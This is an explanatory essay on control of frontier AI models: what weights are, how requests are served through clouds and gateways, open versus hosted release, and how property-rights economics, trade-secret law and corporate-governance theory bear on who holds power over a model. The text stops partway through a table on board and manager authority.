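# Who really controls a frontier AI model: owners, insiders, thieves and governments

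## What a frontier model is made of and what it means to control it

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model, used for tasks such as writing, programming and research, whose abilities match or exceed those of the best models of its time. The company that trains it is called its developer. Developers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and Moonshot AI in China. The developer normally owns the model in law, but running it takes chips and buildings that often belong to another company, and engineers who can quit. A government may also have its own view of who should have access. Control of a model therefore consists of several separate powers, which different people and organisations can hold at the same time.

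### Weights, training and serving

A model is stored on disk as a set of files full of numbers, called weights. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the underlying design as a network of simple processing units in layers, where each weight sets the strength of a connection between two units. Nobody writes the weights by hand. During training, the network processes an example, and an algorithm measures the error in the output and adjusts the weights to make the next error slightly smaller.

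The first and most expensive stage, pre-training, repeats this over billions or trillions of pieces of text, images and sound. It takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, which some developers own and others rent. Post-training then adjusts the same weights further by training the model to imitate example answers and rewarding good results. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Finally, the developer builds a product around the model, with a chat window, filters against harmful content and a connection to the web. GPT-5 is a model in this sense, and ChatGPT is a product built around it. Someone who can switch off a filter in the product can change what users get without changing the model's weights.

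All this spending produces weights that take up little storage space. Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to the company's description, *Kimi K3*. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) put the download at 1.56 terabytes, a little over half a byte per weight, which fits on an ordinary external hard disk. The American research organisation RAND (2024) singled out the weights for protection because they combine the results of the computing, data and research in one object. Someone who obtains them can skip all three. By RAND's account, to use the model that person would need only computing power and the architecture, the layout into which the numbers fit, which an expert might work out from the weights themselves.

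That is right in principle, but the job is harder than it sounds. An H200, a high-end chip from NVIDIA, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the weights of Kimi K3 alone need twelve of them. NVIDIA's published recipes for serving the model call for 32 H200s, or 16 of its newer GB200s, plus an access token for downloading the weights. *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB* describes how one user managed with 16 H200s in two machines. The user tried two serving programs (software that loads the weights onto the chips, feeds in requests and returns the answers). One worked, but the other hit a memory bug while loading the weights, and finding the cause took someone who understood the system. Knowledge of this kind is hard to secure. RAND makes the same point about the ideas behind models' design and training, which are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads.

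Serving a model to customers, also called inference, spreads its weights more widely than training does, because each site that serves the model needs a copy. According to *CloakLM* (2026), a proposal for hiding weights in a chip's memory, training tends to run on purpose-built clusters under tight control, while serving has to run on rented chips and in shared data centres in many places, using the same fixed weights for millions of requests.

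Relatively few jobs inside the developer require direct access to the weights. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) lists training, serving, fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) and interpretability research (the study of a model's inner workings) among the operations that do. Most other work can go through an interface that takes in questions and returns answers. Even so, Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) acknowledges that many individuals have access to a large model's weights because many teams work on it, and recommends granting access only to those who need it and only for as long as they need it.

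### The path of one request

Suppose an employee of an insurance company wants Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 to summarise a contract. The insurer buys access to the model through Amazon Bedrock, a service from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, that hosts models from several developers.

The employee's application turns the text into a request and attaches a credential, which determines what the caller may use and how much of it. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (2026) explains that the credential may be a session token, for a person logged in to a website, or an API key, for a program that calls the model directly (an API, or application programming interface, is a channel between programs). At this stage the maker of the application can read the text, alter it or fail to send it. The insurer's administrators can cancel the key. They can also make Claude Fable 5.2 unavailable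 to everyone in the company by forbidding the account setting it requires.

At many firms, requests next pass through a gateway, a service that forwards them to the models of several developers and combines the bills. The encryption that protected the text over the internet usually ends there. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026) explains that a dishonest or careless operator can then read the prompt and the credentials, substitute a cheaper model, edit the answer or invent the usage figures, while returning a response that looks normal to the customer. According to *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026), a gateway may also silently drop the earlier part of a long conversation or cut the answer short.

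The request then reaches Bedrock, where AWS checks the key and the account's settings. Anthropic makes human review a condition of access to this model, as described in AWS's *Data retention*. AWS rejects requests from any account that has not agreed to review, unless it has a special exemption. If the account has agreed, AWS keeps its prompts and answers for up to 30 days and may read them, but does not pass them to Anthropic. AWS can also suspend a customer's access to one model or the whole service for breaking the rules, according to *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*.

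The machines that hold the weights sit behind these checks. AWS keeps each developer's models in its own separate accounts, which the developers cannot enter, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. On these machines, the serving software splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and runs them through the weights to produce the answer one token at a time. This does not change the weights. Whoever administers the machines could in principle read or change the text during processing, unless the operator uses confidential computing. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026) describes this as a hardware protection that keeps data unreadable even to the cloud company.

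The serving layer can also alter answers by accident. Anthropic serves Claude on chips from Amazon, NVIDIA and Google. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the company admitted that three separate bugs in this layer made Claude's answers worse in the summer of 2025. One was in the compiler, the program that translates the model's calculations into instructions for Google's chips. InfoQ (2025) reported that it affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. An engineer with the right access could presumably introduce a similar fault deliberately.

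The answer returns by the same route as the question, and everyone along the way can again read, trim or withhold it. Anthropic takes no part in this exchange, but it influenced it beforehand by training the weights and agreeing conditions with AWS. If the employee had used Anthropic's own website, Anthropic would have checked the credentials and decided what to keep.

### Six powers over a model

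The insurer in this example can use the model but cannot take a copy of it. AWS can refuse a customer, but it did not train the model and cannot decide what the next version will be like. The word "control" is too broad to describe these differences, so it helps to split it into six powers.

Control over a frontier model consists of six powers. The first is to copy its weights. Distillation, which means training another model on the original model's answers, carries over some of its abilities without copying the weights. The second power is to run the model, which means putting inputs through the weights to get outputs. The third is to change it by training the weights further. The fourth is to grant or refuse others access, and the fifth is to stop the model by deleting the weights, unloading them from the chips or cutting the connection. The sixth is to take the income from it.

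None of the six automatically brings the others. When a customer tunes a model on Bedrock, AWS creates a private copy for that customer, who can therefore change the model without ever holding its weights. A model can also stop running while its weights stay intact. Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2025) reports that a network routing mistake at the company on 14 December 2025 kept requests to Claude Opus 4.5 and the Sonnet models from completing for 78 minutes. During the outage, the people who could edit the routing settings had more control over whether those models ran than anyone on the company's board.

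### Hosted access and downloadable weights

How these powers are divided depends mainly on whether the developer releases the weights. Bengio and colleagues describe a range of release options. At one end, outsiders cannot use the model at all. Next come models that people can use through an app, then through an API, then through an API that also permits fine-tuning. These three are forms of hosted access, in which the user sends requests to a server and never receives the weights. Further along are open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. At the far end, the developer also publishes the training data and code.

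The table compares a model that a developer offers through a cloud company with Kimi K3, whose weights are open to download.

| Power | Hosted through a cloud company | Kimi K3, open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Copy | Developer; the cloud company's machines also hold a copy | Anyone with 1.56 terabytes of storage |
| Run | Cloud company, when a customer asks | Anyone with about 16 high-end chips and the skill to use them |
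| Change | Developer; sometimes a customer, on a private copy | Anyone with a copy and enough chips to train it |
| Grant or refuse access | Cloud company, on conditions the developer sets | Each host, for its own copy |
| Stop | Cloud company on its servers, developer on its own | Each host, for its own copy |
| Take the income | Both, as their contract provides | Each host; large ones need an agreement with Moonshot AI |

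Whoever downloads a model's weights gains most of the six powers over it. Amazon, which released the weights of its own model Ergo on 1 December 2026, reports customers saying that open weights "put them in control of their AI" (Amazon (2026)). They mean that they can run the model on their own hardware and customise it with their own data, which are two of the six powers. Users of open weights also gain privacy. The NTIA, an agency of the US Department of Commerce, notes that they need not share any data with the developer, which also makes misuse harder to monitor.

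A developer that releases a model's weights keeps some control over it. Dries Buytaert (2026), in *Responsibility follows control*, argues that open weights "unbundle" control: the developer decides how to train and test the model and whether to release it, the website that distributes the weights decides what checks to run on the files, and the company that builds a product decides what data and tools the model can reach. Buytaert, who founded the Drupal software project, favours open weights and wants regulation to follow this division, though one can accept his description without supporting that policy. He also acknowledges that after release the developer can no longer recall every copy, watch how people use the model or make sure that its safeguards stay on. Moonshot AI nevertheless released the weights of a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in November 2026, according to TechNode's *Moonshot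 AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). The download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, includes the commands for serving the model.

The bottom row of the table is unlike the others. Under the Kimi K3 licence, a business that sells access to models and, counting its affiliates, takes more than 20 million dollars in revenue over any twelve months must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot AI before using the model commercially. On the day Willison reported the release, seven companies were offering Kimi K3, most of them at Moonshot AI's own price. The licence gives Moonshot AI a legal claim against a large host that has not signed an agreement, but it does not physically prevent that host from running the model.

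### Control on paper and control in practice

Lawyers describe this gap using the terms de jure and de facto control. De jure control consists of the powers that law, contract or a company charter assigns to a party. De facto control consists of the powers a party can exercise in practice, whether or not it has the right to.

A rented flat shows how someone can have a legal right to control something without having the power to do so in practice. Suppose the lease allows the landlord in for repairs on a day's notice, but the tenant changes the locks. The landlord still owns the flat and has the same rights under the lease, but the tenant alone now decides who gets in. The landlord can go to court, and if the judge agrees, officers of the court can bring a locksmith and restore the landlord's access some weeks later.

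So a right on paper is valuable where somebody will enforce it, but how valuable depends on how long enforcement takes and what the other side can do in the meantime. Someone holding a model's weights can make a second copy of the model while the case is waiting, which a tenant cannot do with a flat. Who is in control may also depend on which power is in question. A tenant who controls the door has no power to sell the flat, and an engineer who can copy a model's weights may have no way of earning money from them.

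### The parties

Seven kinds of party hold these powers or compete for them. Shareholders own the developer and have a claim on its profits, but few have ever had access to the weights. The board appoints the company's managers and can dismiss them. Managers decide what to train, whom to serve and when to release. Staff, including contractors, do the work, and some of them have the access keys and know how the system runs. Cloud suppliers own many of the chips and data centres, and on a service like Bedrock they also deal with the customer. Thieves have no legal rights over the model, but a successful one would have a copy. Governments can change legal rights by statute or by order, and they command the police and courts on which everyone else's rights depend.

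## The case that control follows legal ownership

The legal owner has the most obvious claim to control a model. On this view, the developer decides everything about its model that it has not signed away, and other parties hold only the powers that the developer or a statute has given them. Economists have built a theory of the firm on the same idea. *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) set it out, and *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and Moore, 1990) extended it to many owners and workers. Oliver Hart shared the 2016 Nobel prize in economics partly for this work. Patrick Schmitz, an economist at the University of Cologne, calls the theory the leading modern explanation of why some transactions take place inside firms and others in the market.

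### Who decides where a contract has a gap

In an example from Grossman and Hart, a publisher orders a fixed number of copies of a book from a printer, then wants a second run that the contract doesn't cover. The printer decides whether to print again because it owns the press. The publisher has a specific right to the copies it ordered, but ownership gives the printer the residual control rights, meaning the right to decide on every use of the asset that contract and law leave open.

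Listing every use of the press in every circumstance would cost the two far too much, so their contract is incomplete. For Grossman and Hart, owning an asset means holding the residual control rights over it, which are the rights to decide whatever the contract leaves open. Contracts about frontier models probably have larger gaps than most. Before training, neither side knows exactly what the model will be able to do, so they cannot easily agree who decides what happens if it turns out to be good at breaking into computers, or if a government asks to see it before release.

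When a gap appears, the parties can negotiate. The theory assumes that both know the same facts and can bargain at no cost, so the publisher and the printer will agree on a second run whenever it is worth more than it costs. Ownership affects the price because the printer can refuse, so the publisher has to pay enough to make accepting worthwhile. A party's outside option is what it would get without a deal, and a better outside option brings it a larger share of the gains.

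People who foresee this hold back from investments whose rewards somebody else could bargain away. Hart's Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (2017), describes a power station that needs clean coal from the mine beside it, but whose contract does not cover every impurity that might matter. Ten years later the mine can legally deliver high-ash coal and ask a high price for anything better, because bringing coal from elsewhere would cost the power station even more. Builders who expect this may put the power station halfway between several mines, despite the higher transport costs. Buying the mine would solve the problem, since an owner can order low-ash coal and dismiss a manager who refuses. But the mine's manager, now an employee, would need permission to try a new idea and could lose part of the reward for it. Every arrangement discourages somebody, so ownership should go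 to the party whose investment matters most.

Hart and Moore define ownership solely as the right to exclude others from an asset, and show how this right also gives the owner power over people. In their example, a chef could spend 100 on learning a cuisine that is worth 240 to one rich passenger on a yacht. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef has to reach agreement with both the skipper and the passenger. The chef would get only 80 from a three-way split, less than the cost of learning the cuisine, so the chef doesn't learn it. If the passenger owns the yacht, the chef doesn't need this skipper's agreement, because other skippers are easy to hire. The chef then gets 120 from a two-way split with the passenger, and so learns the cuisine.

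The same reasoning explains why a developer's staff tend to do what its owners want. Luigi Zingales, a former student of Hart's, contrasts a chief executive who dismisses a United Airlines pilot with a traveller who stops flying United. Only the chief executive takes away the aircraft and organisation that make the pilot's skills valuable. An engineer who has spent years on one developer's training code is in much the same position.

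### A worked example with weights

Suppose a developer can spend 30 to adapt its model to one cloud company's chips, which raises the joint value of working together from 40 to 100. No contract can require the work, because a judge could not tell whether the engineers had done it well. Afterwards the two companies bargain, and each receives its outside option (what it could earn without the other) plus half of the remaining joint value.

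If the developer owns the weights, it could take them elsewhere and earn 50 with the investment or 20 without it. The cloud company would earn nothing alone. If the developer invests, the companies have 100 to divide. The developer gets the 50 it could earn elsewhere plus half of the remaining 50, for a total of 75, or 45 after the investment's cost of 30. If it doesn't invest, they have only 40 to divide, and the developer gets 20 plus half of the remaining 20, for a total of 30. The developer therefore invests, because it keeps 45 rather than 30.

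If the cloud company owns the weights, it could earn 30 on its own if the developer invests and 20 if the developer doesn't, while the developer could earn nothing on its own either way. The developer then nets 5 by investing and 10 by not investing. So it doesn't invest, and the companies miss a gain of 60 that would have cost 30.

The table adds a third arrangement, in which the cloud company still owns the weights but the developer can leave with a working copy and earn 50 or 20 from it.

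| Arrangement | Developer's net gain if it invests | Net gain if it does not | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer owns the weights | 50 + ½(100 − 50) − 30 = 45 | 20 + ½(40 − 20) = 30 | Invests |
| Cloud company owns the weights | ½(100 − 30) − 30 = 5 | ½(40 − 20) = 10 | Does not invest |
| Cloud company owns the weights, developer can leave with a copy | 50 + ½(100 − 50 − 30) − 30 = 30 | 20 + ½(40 − 20 − 20) = 20 | Invests |

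The investment adds 60 to the joint value, and the developer's half of that, 30, exactly covers the cost. The developer's decision therefore depends on whether the investment improves its own outside option more than the cloud company's. Similarly, in Grossman and Hart's general model, a manager deciding how much to invest gives as much weight to what would happen if the negotiation failed as to what happens when it succeeds, even though it never fails.

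The cloud company would like the developer to invest because, as owner, it would then receive 65 instead of 30. It could easily compensate the developer for the 5 the developer would lose by investing. Hart accepts that such a payment would solve the problem if a contract could specify the work. The theory therefore depends on some part of the investment being impossible to specify in a contract.

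The developer behaves differently in the last two rows of the table, although legal title is the same in both. Control follows legal ownership only if something makes the copy worthless to a party that does not own it, which a court can do. If leaving with the copy carries an expected penalty of 50, the developer gains nothing by leaving, and its choice is again between 5 and 10. The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, so a fine of 500 with a one-in-ten chance of payment would be enough. If the chance fell to one in fifty, the expected penalty would be only 10, and the developer would invest, netting 25 rather than 15. The developer's choice changes at an expected penalty of 40.

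Enforcing its title makes the cloud company poorer in this example. It ends up with 30 if the expected penalty is 50, but with 40 if there is no penalty, because the investment then goes ahead. According to the theory, the two companies would see this at the start and make the developer the owner in return for a payment to the cloud company.

Hart and Moore also conclude that two assets that are useless apart should have the same owner. This applies only partly to weights and chips, because the weights are worthless without chips but the chips can run other models. A real cloud company therefore usually has a better outside option than the zero in the first row.

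Evidence from the insurance industry fits the theory. Grossman and Hart looked at who owns the list of clients, an asset that consists of information, as weights do. If the agent owns the list, the insurer cannot approach those clients without the agent's permission. Agents who owned their lists brought in about 65 per cent of premiums in property and casualty insurance, but about 12 per cent in life insurance. Grossman and Hart attribute the difference to how much renewals depend on the agent's effort. Customers renew car or fire policies often, and good service affects whether they do, whereas most life policies run for many years anyway.

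VoxEU, a website on economic research, describes a similar pattern in American long-distance trucking. Once on-board computers could record how drivers treated their trucks, ownership shifted from the drivers to the trucking companies, because drivers no longer had to own their trucks to have a reason to look after them. Both cases concern who becomes the owner when everyone respects ownership, and do not test whether an owner stays in control after somebody takes a copy of the list.

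### What the law protects

A developer has no single legal title to its weights, as a mine owner has to a mine. Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that weights are probably not covered even by copyright, the natural candidate because it lets an author forbid anyone to copy a work. American copyright requires a human author, and an automated process sets the weights. Even if a court accepted the developer's staff as the authors, weights are functional, and copyright does not protect function. A developer could answer that its staff shape the model's behaviour by choosing the data and the training method. Henderson and Lemley grant that this influence can be considerable, but nobody chooses the individual weights.

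No American court had clearly established copyright in model weights by mid-2026, according to Sidley Austin's chapter on the United States in the legal guide Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026*. The law firm is just as doubtful about patents, because bare numbers do not fall into any category that American patent law covers.

The European Union has a separate right in databases, which requires the contents to be arranged in a systematic or methodical way. Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?* questions whether weights are arranged this way, though it notes that a more recent European ruling took a broader view and accepted that a topographical map can qualify. *How to protect an AI trained model* (2026), by the French law firm Dreyfus, rules out the database right and recommends trade secret law instead.

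Under the American Defend Trade Secrets Act, information is a trade secret if it is valuable because other people do not know it and cannot readily find it out, and if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret. Examples of such measures, according to Chambers, are tiered access, encryption, monitoring for unauthorised extraction, procedures for staff who join or leave, and confidentiality agreements. The protection needs no registration and can last indefinitely, but it does not stop a competitor from developing the same thing independently. Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* points out that it also does not forbid reverse engineering of a publicly available product, which makes distillation a hard case.

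The requirement of reasonable measures means that a developer's legal control of its weights depends partly on its practical control. Unlike a landlord, who still owns a flat after leaving the front door open, a developer that leaves its weights unsecured may lose its main legal right to them. If many teams can read the weights, as Google DeepMind has acknowledged is the case with large models, a judge might well ask whether they all needed to.

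Mondaq's *Can You Keep an AI Secret?* warns that new safety and transparency rules may require disclosures that weaken a trade secret claim. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Will Force Trade Secret Calculus Shift, Escalate Tactics* (2026), the lawyer John F. Marsh predicts that AI will make more information too easy to obtain for trade secret law to protect. Model weights look safer than customer lists, since nobody can work out trillions of numbers from public sources.

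Contracts fill some of the gaps. Staff sign confidentiality agreements, customers accept terms of use, and cloud companies negotiate their own terms. But a contract binds only those who agreed to it, so a stranger who receives a copy of the weights has not breached one. Henderson and Lemley doubt that developers could enforce even the terms that customers accept. If a developer has no copyright in its weights or in the model's answers, it is unclear what it is licensing. Federal copyright law may also preempt, or override, a state contract claim that would in effect recreate copyright. As of 2025, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had sued for damages or an injunction over its terms, although some had suspended accounts.

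The uncertainty over whether copyright covers model weights matters most for open weights. Moonshot AI has published Kimi K3, so it cannot claim that the weights are secret. Its demand that large hosts sign a separate agreement rests on contract and on a copyright that may not exist. Large hosts may sign anyway, because they are established businesses that would rather pay a fee than fight a lawsuit they might lose.

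### What a court can do

If an engineer takes a developer's weights to a rival company in the same country, the developer can ask a court for an injunction ordering the rival to stop using the weights and give them up. An American judge weighs the developer's chance of winning, whether the harm would be irreparable, the balance of hardship and the public interest. The developer has to prove irreparable harm. Each side can demand evidence from the other, which according to Chambers can include source code and, where relevant, the weights. In extraordinary circumstances, the Defend Trade Secrets Act lets a judge order a seizure before the other side knows about the case.

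If the developer wins a trade-secret suit, it can recover its own losses and the rival's gains, or a reasonable royalty, with extra damages if the theft was wilful and malicious. Prosecutors can separately bring charges under the Economic Espionage Act, as they have against a former Google engineer. Stealing a trade secret carries up to ten years in prison, or fifteen if the thief means to benefit a foreign government.

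All these remedies work by putting pressure on people. The court threatens to take the rival's money, jail its managers and stop it from doing business, so the managers delete the files to avoid punishment. The judge cannot be certain that no other copy exists, but a company that secretly kept one would need staff to run it, and any of them could report the company.

A court cannot penalize a holder it cannot identify. An American developer can sue an unknown person as "John Doe" and demand records from internet companies, but this works only if the records reveal who the holder is. If the holder is abroad, the developer may know who they are and still be unable to stop them. Chambers notes that the United States belongs to no broad treaty on enforcing civil judgments in such cases, so the developer would have to persuade a foreign court. Criminal law has a similar limit because some countries,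 including China, do not extradite their own citizens. A holder who never travels to the United States and keeps no money there can ignore an American order. Such a holder faces an expected penalty close to zero and can use the copy much as an owner would.

The number of copies matters too, as Meta found with its Llama model. After the weights leaked in 2023, Meta sent copyright takedown requests to have unofficial copies removed. According to Henderson and Lemley, it gave up as the copies spread and people began to contest the requests. At least one request went to GitHub, an American company within reach of the courts. Meta released the next version openly four months later, so it may not have tried very hard. A developer that meant to keep its model closed would have more reason to persist, though it would face the same doubt about copyright.

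### Objections to the theory

In 1999, Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole raised the objection that troubled economists most. Even if two companies can't foresee what will happen, they can foresee that each will put some value on continuing to work together, and they can agree now on how to divide that value. The difficulty is getting both to report it truthfully later.

Hart explains the solution with the coal mine. The mine's manager states what it costs to supply the coal. The power station can accept this figure or challenge it with a lower one. If it challenges, the manager pays a large fine to a third party and then chooses whether to supply coal at a price halfway between the two figures. Supplying at that price would lose money if the manager's figure were true, so a manager who agrees to supply must have lied, and the power station collects the fine. If the manager refuses, the power station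 pays a fine too. Under these rules the manager does best by telling the truth, and the parties can divide the gains properly without relying on ownership.

Eighteen years after Maskin and Tirole published the idea, Hart replied that he knew of no contract like this. He did not think the absence of such contracts rescued the original model. He concluded that people who write contracts are not fully rational, and with John Moore he developed a different account, in which a party that feels badly treated does worse work while still meeting the contract's literal terms.

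Hart, Ernst Fehr and Christian Zehnder tested this account in a laboratory. Buyers could offer sellers either a fixed price or a range from which the buyer would choose later. Many chose the fixed price, although fully rational buyers should prefer the range, which makes a deal possible even when the seller's costs are high. The fixed price earned them more, because sellers often retaliated when the buyer had discretion over the price. Ownership still matters in this newer account, because some negotiations fail and leave the parties with their outside options. Hart described the attempt to explain the limits of contracts and firms as "only partial success".

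This dispute has a limited effect on the case that control follows legal ownership. Maskin and Tirole challenge the explanation of why contracts have gaps, but real contracts do have them, and somebody has to decide what happens when a contract doesn't cover a situation.

Enforcement is a more serious problem. *Assets, Attributes, and Ownership* objects that the theory assumes perfect enforcement of residual control rights, but enforcement is costly and other people can capture part of what the owner is supposed to have. Grossman and Hart "virtually define ownership as the power to exercise control", with an exception for rights that a government or another party has taken by force. Control follows ownership automatically under that definition, so the definition can't show that control follows legal title. If ownership means legal title, the theory holds only as far as courts can enforce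 that title, which is why the economist Yoram Barzel defined economic rights by what a person can expect to get out of an asset.

A defender of the theory can answer that courts can reach most of the people a developer deals with. Customers, suppliers, investors and staff usually have names, addresses and something to lose, and a penalty does not have to be certain to deter them. The argument is a good one for two of the six powers, taking the income from a model and granting access to it on a large scale, because both require a visible business. It is weaker for copying, running and changing a model, which anyone who has the weights can do in private. Somebody who copies the weights gains the power to run and change the model, while the owner can still do both. These powers therefore don't fit Zingales's description of control as zero-sum, in which one party's gain is another's loss, although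 control of a yacht or a mine does.

Ownership also gives less power over people who are hard to replace. Hart accepts that buying the coal mine would achieve little if only its current manager could run it, because the manager could demand a huge pay rise before agreeing to change the coal. Grossman and Hart avoid this problem by assuming an owner can always find a subordinate to carry out orders. Training a frontier model takes rare skills, so an owner who locks out the best researchers keeps the current model but may struggle to produce the next one.

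Most of a developer's shareholders never give an order. Grossman and Hart treat shareholders as a group that has control and delegates it to the board of directors, but Hart and Moore admit that their model cannot explain this delegation. In a later passage that VoxEU quotes, they explain that if everyone concerned can bargain to reach the best result, it is hard to see why authority or delegation should matter.

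## The case that control belongs to those who run the company

Berle and Means (1932) argued in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* that a shareholder in one of the largest American companies of their day could own part of it without controlling any of it. In the nineteenth century, the owners of a typical business ran it themselves or picked the people who did. By the 1920s, a single company could have hundreds of thousands of owners. Someone who bought its shares gave up control over the wealth they invested and became, in their words, "merely recipient of the wages of capital". If frontier developers are like this, the managers who decide when to train a model and whom to serve control it, even if they own hardly any of the company.

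### Companies without a dominant owner

Gardiner Means, the economist of the pair, had published the figures a year earlier. *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry* (Means, 1931) distinguishes interests in a company, which are expectations of benefiting from it, from powers over it. When a child inherits a business, the child has the interests and the child's guardian has the powers. For a model, taking the income is an interest, and the other five powers make up what Means called control.

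In practice, Means treated control as the power to choose most of the board. The table shows who had that power at the 200 largest American railroads, utilities and industrial companies at the end of 1929.

| Type of control | How it works | Share of companies | Share of their assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost complete ownership | One person or small group holds nearly all the shares, as the Ford family did | 6% | 4% |
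| Majority | One person or small group holds more than half the shares | 5% | 2% |
| Legal device | A chain of holding companies or a class of shares without votes lets a small investment control a large company | 21% | 22% |
| Minority | One large block attracts enough support from other shareholders to win elections | 23% | 14% |
| Management | No block is large enough, so the managers in effect choose the board | 44% | 58% |

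Receivers ran the remaining 1 per cent. The percentages are approximate, because Means had fairly reliable information on nearly two-thirds of the companies but relied on newspaper reports and informed guesses for many of the others.

The Pennsylvania Railroad was an extreme case of management control. Its largest shareholder owned 0.34 per cent of the stock, and the 20 largest together owned 2.7 per cent. No director or officer held as much as 0.1 per cent. At the annual election, a small shareholder could abstain, attend and cast a few votes, or sign a proxy form that gave the votes to a committee. The managers appointed the committee and the committee elected the directors, so the managers could virtually choose their own successors. Means's closest parallel was the Catholic Church, where the Pope appoints the cardinals who elect the next Pope.

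This mechanism needs scattered shares, which were less common in other countries. *Corporate Ownership Around the World* (La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer, 1998) traced the votes in the 20 largest listed companies in each of 27 rich economies, mostly in 1995 and 1996. It counted a company as widely held if nobody controlled more than 20 per cent of its votes, directly or through other companies. By that definition, 36 per cent of the companies were widely held, while families controlled 30 per cent and governments 18 per cent. With a threshold of 10 per cent, the widely held share fell to 24 per cent. Berle and Means were still right about large American companies, as 16 of the 20 were widely held at the 20 per cent threshold.

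A developer's size alone doesn't show that its managers are in control, so it is necessary to check who holds the votes. La Porta and colleagues concluded that in most countries the main danger is a controlling shareholder who takes advantage of the smaller ones, rather than managers who answer to nobody.

But many controlling shareholders also help to run the company. Bill Gates had 23.7 percent of the votes in Microsoft at the time and was also its co-founder and chief executive, so it was hardly useful to ask whether the owner or the manager controlled it. The international evidence therefore weakens the claim that large companies lack a dominant owner more than the claim that the people who run a company control it.

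### Agency costs and the steps of a decision

Managers who own little of a company lose little when their mistakes hurt it. They may release a model early for the prestige, or spend the shareholders' money on chips for a project they like. Economists treat the owner as a principal and the manager as an agent, who acts on the principal's behalf but has different interests.

Michael Jensen and William Meckling gave the standard definition of the resulting agency costs in 1976. TheoryHub, an online guide to academic theories, summarises them as what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on bonding (giving assurances of good behaviour), and the loss that remains because their interests still differ. A developer's board might monitor by paying outside experts to test a model before release, and the chief executive might bond by agreeing not to sell any shares for five years.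 If monitoring costs 5 and cuts the expected loss from 12 to 4, total agency costs fall from 12 to 9. It makes sense to accept the remaining loss of 4 if preventing it would cost more than that.

Companies with this problem have nevertheless thrived. *Separation of Ownership and Control* (Fama and Jensen, 1983) attributes their survival to how they divide up decisions. A decision has four steps: proposing a course of action (initiation), approving it (ratification), carrying it out (implementation), and measuring the results and rewarding or punishing those responsible (monitoring). Initiation and implementation make up decision management, while ratification and monitoring make up decision control. If managers do not bear the financial consequences of a decision, the company needs to give decision control to someone other than the people who manage it. Auditors apply the same principle when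 they recommend that a clerk who sends out bills should not also record the payments.

The release of a model fits this scheme roughly as follows.

| Step | What happens | Who would normally do it |
|---|---|---|
| Initiation | A team proposes a release date, a price, a form of access and a set of safeguards | Research and product managers |
| Ratification | Somebody approves, delays or refuses the release | The board for a major release, senior managers for a small one |
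| Implementation | Engineers load the weights onto the serving machines and open access | Managers and staff |
| Monitoring | Somebody reviews misuse, faults and sales, then decides on pay, promotion or dismissal | The board for senior managers, senior managers for everyone else |

Safety testing could be part of either the proposal to release a model or decision control, so the same tests could have quite different effects on who controls the release. Testing is part of the proposal if the team that wants the release runs the tests and writes the summary. It is part of decision control if the testers report to the board and the release team cannot dismiss them.

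Fama and Jensen think a board should leave proposals to the people with the relevant knowledge, because in a large organisation that knowledge is spread among many people and hard to pass on. They even expect senior managers to sit on the board and nominate outside directors, because managers know what the company needs. This is sensible, but it means the board learns much of what it knows from the people it is supposed to control.

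### Formal and real authority

A board can have the legal right to refuse a release and still approve whatever managers suggest. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. How far the two diverge depends on who has the information.

In their model, a principal with formal authority and an agent face several possible projects that look alike until someone investigates. At an AI developer, these could be the board and its managers, choosing between different ways to release a model. The board has probability E of learning what each option is worth, and the managers have probability e. An informed board picks the option it likes best. If only the managers are informed, they recommend their own favourite and the board approves it, because at least one option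 would be very harmful and approving the recommendation is safer than picking blindly. If neither side is informed, nothing goes ahead.

The managers' real authority is therefore (1 − E)e, the chance that the board is uninformed multiplied by the chance that the managers are informed. If E is 0.2 and e is 0.9, the managers get their way in 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 per cent, of cases. The board decides 20 per cent, and 8 per cent go undecided.

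Formal authority affects the decision only when both sides are informed, because otherwise they have no disagreement to settle. With these numbers, both sides are informed in 0.2 × 0.9, or 18 per cent, of cases. If the board gave up its right to decide and everyone worked as hard as before, the other 82 per cent of cases would turn out the same.

A better-informed board would take back some control, but its managers would investigate less. Managers investigate options because they might get the one they want, and the more often the board overrules them, the less they gain from the effort. In the model, managers increase their effort, e, until the burden of a little more equals (1 − E)b, where E measures how well informed the board is and b is what the managers' favourite option is worth to them. If that burden rises in proportion to e, then raising E from 0.2 to 0.5 cuts e from 0.9 to about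 0.56.

In the next table, the board's favourite option is worth 100 to the owners. The last two columns show the owners' average gain if the managers' favourite is worth 80 to the owners, and if it is worth 60.

| Chance each side is informed | Managers decide | Board decides | Undecided | Owners' gain (80) | Owners' gain (60) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board 0.2, managers 0.9 | 72% | 20% | 8% | 77.6 | 63.2 |
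| Board 0.5, managers still 0.9 | 45% | 50% | 5% | 86.0 | 77.0 |
| Board 0.5, managers 0.56 | 28% | 50% | 22% | 72.5 | 66.9 |

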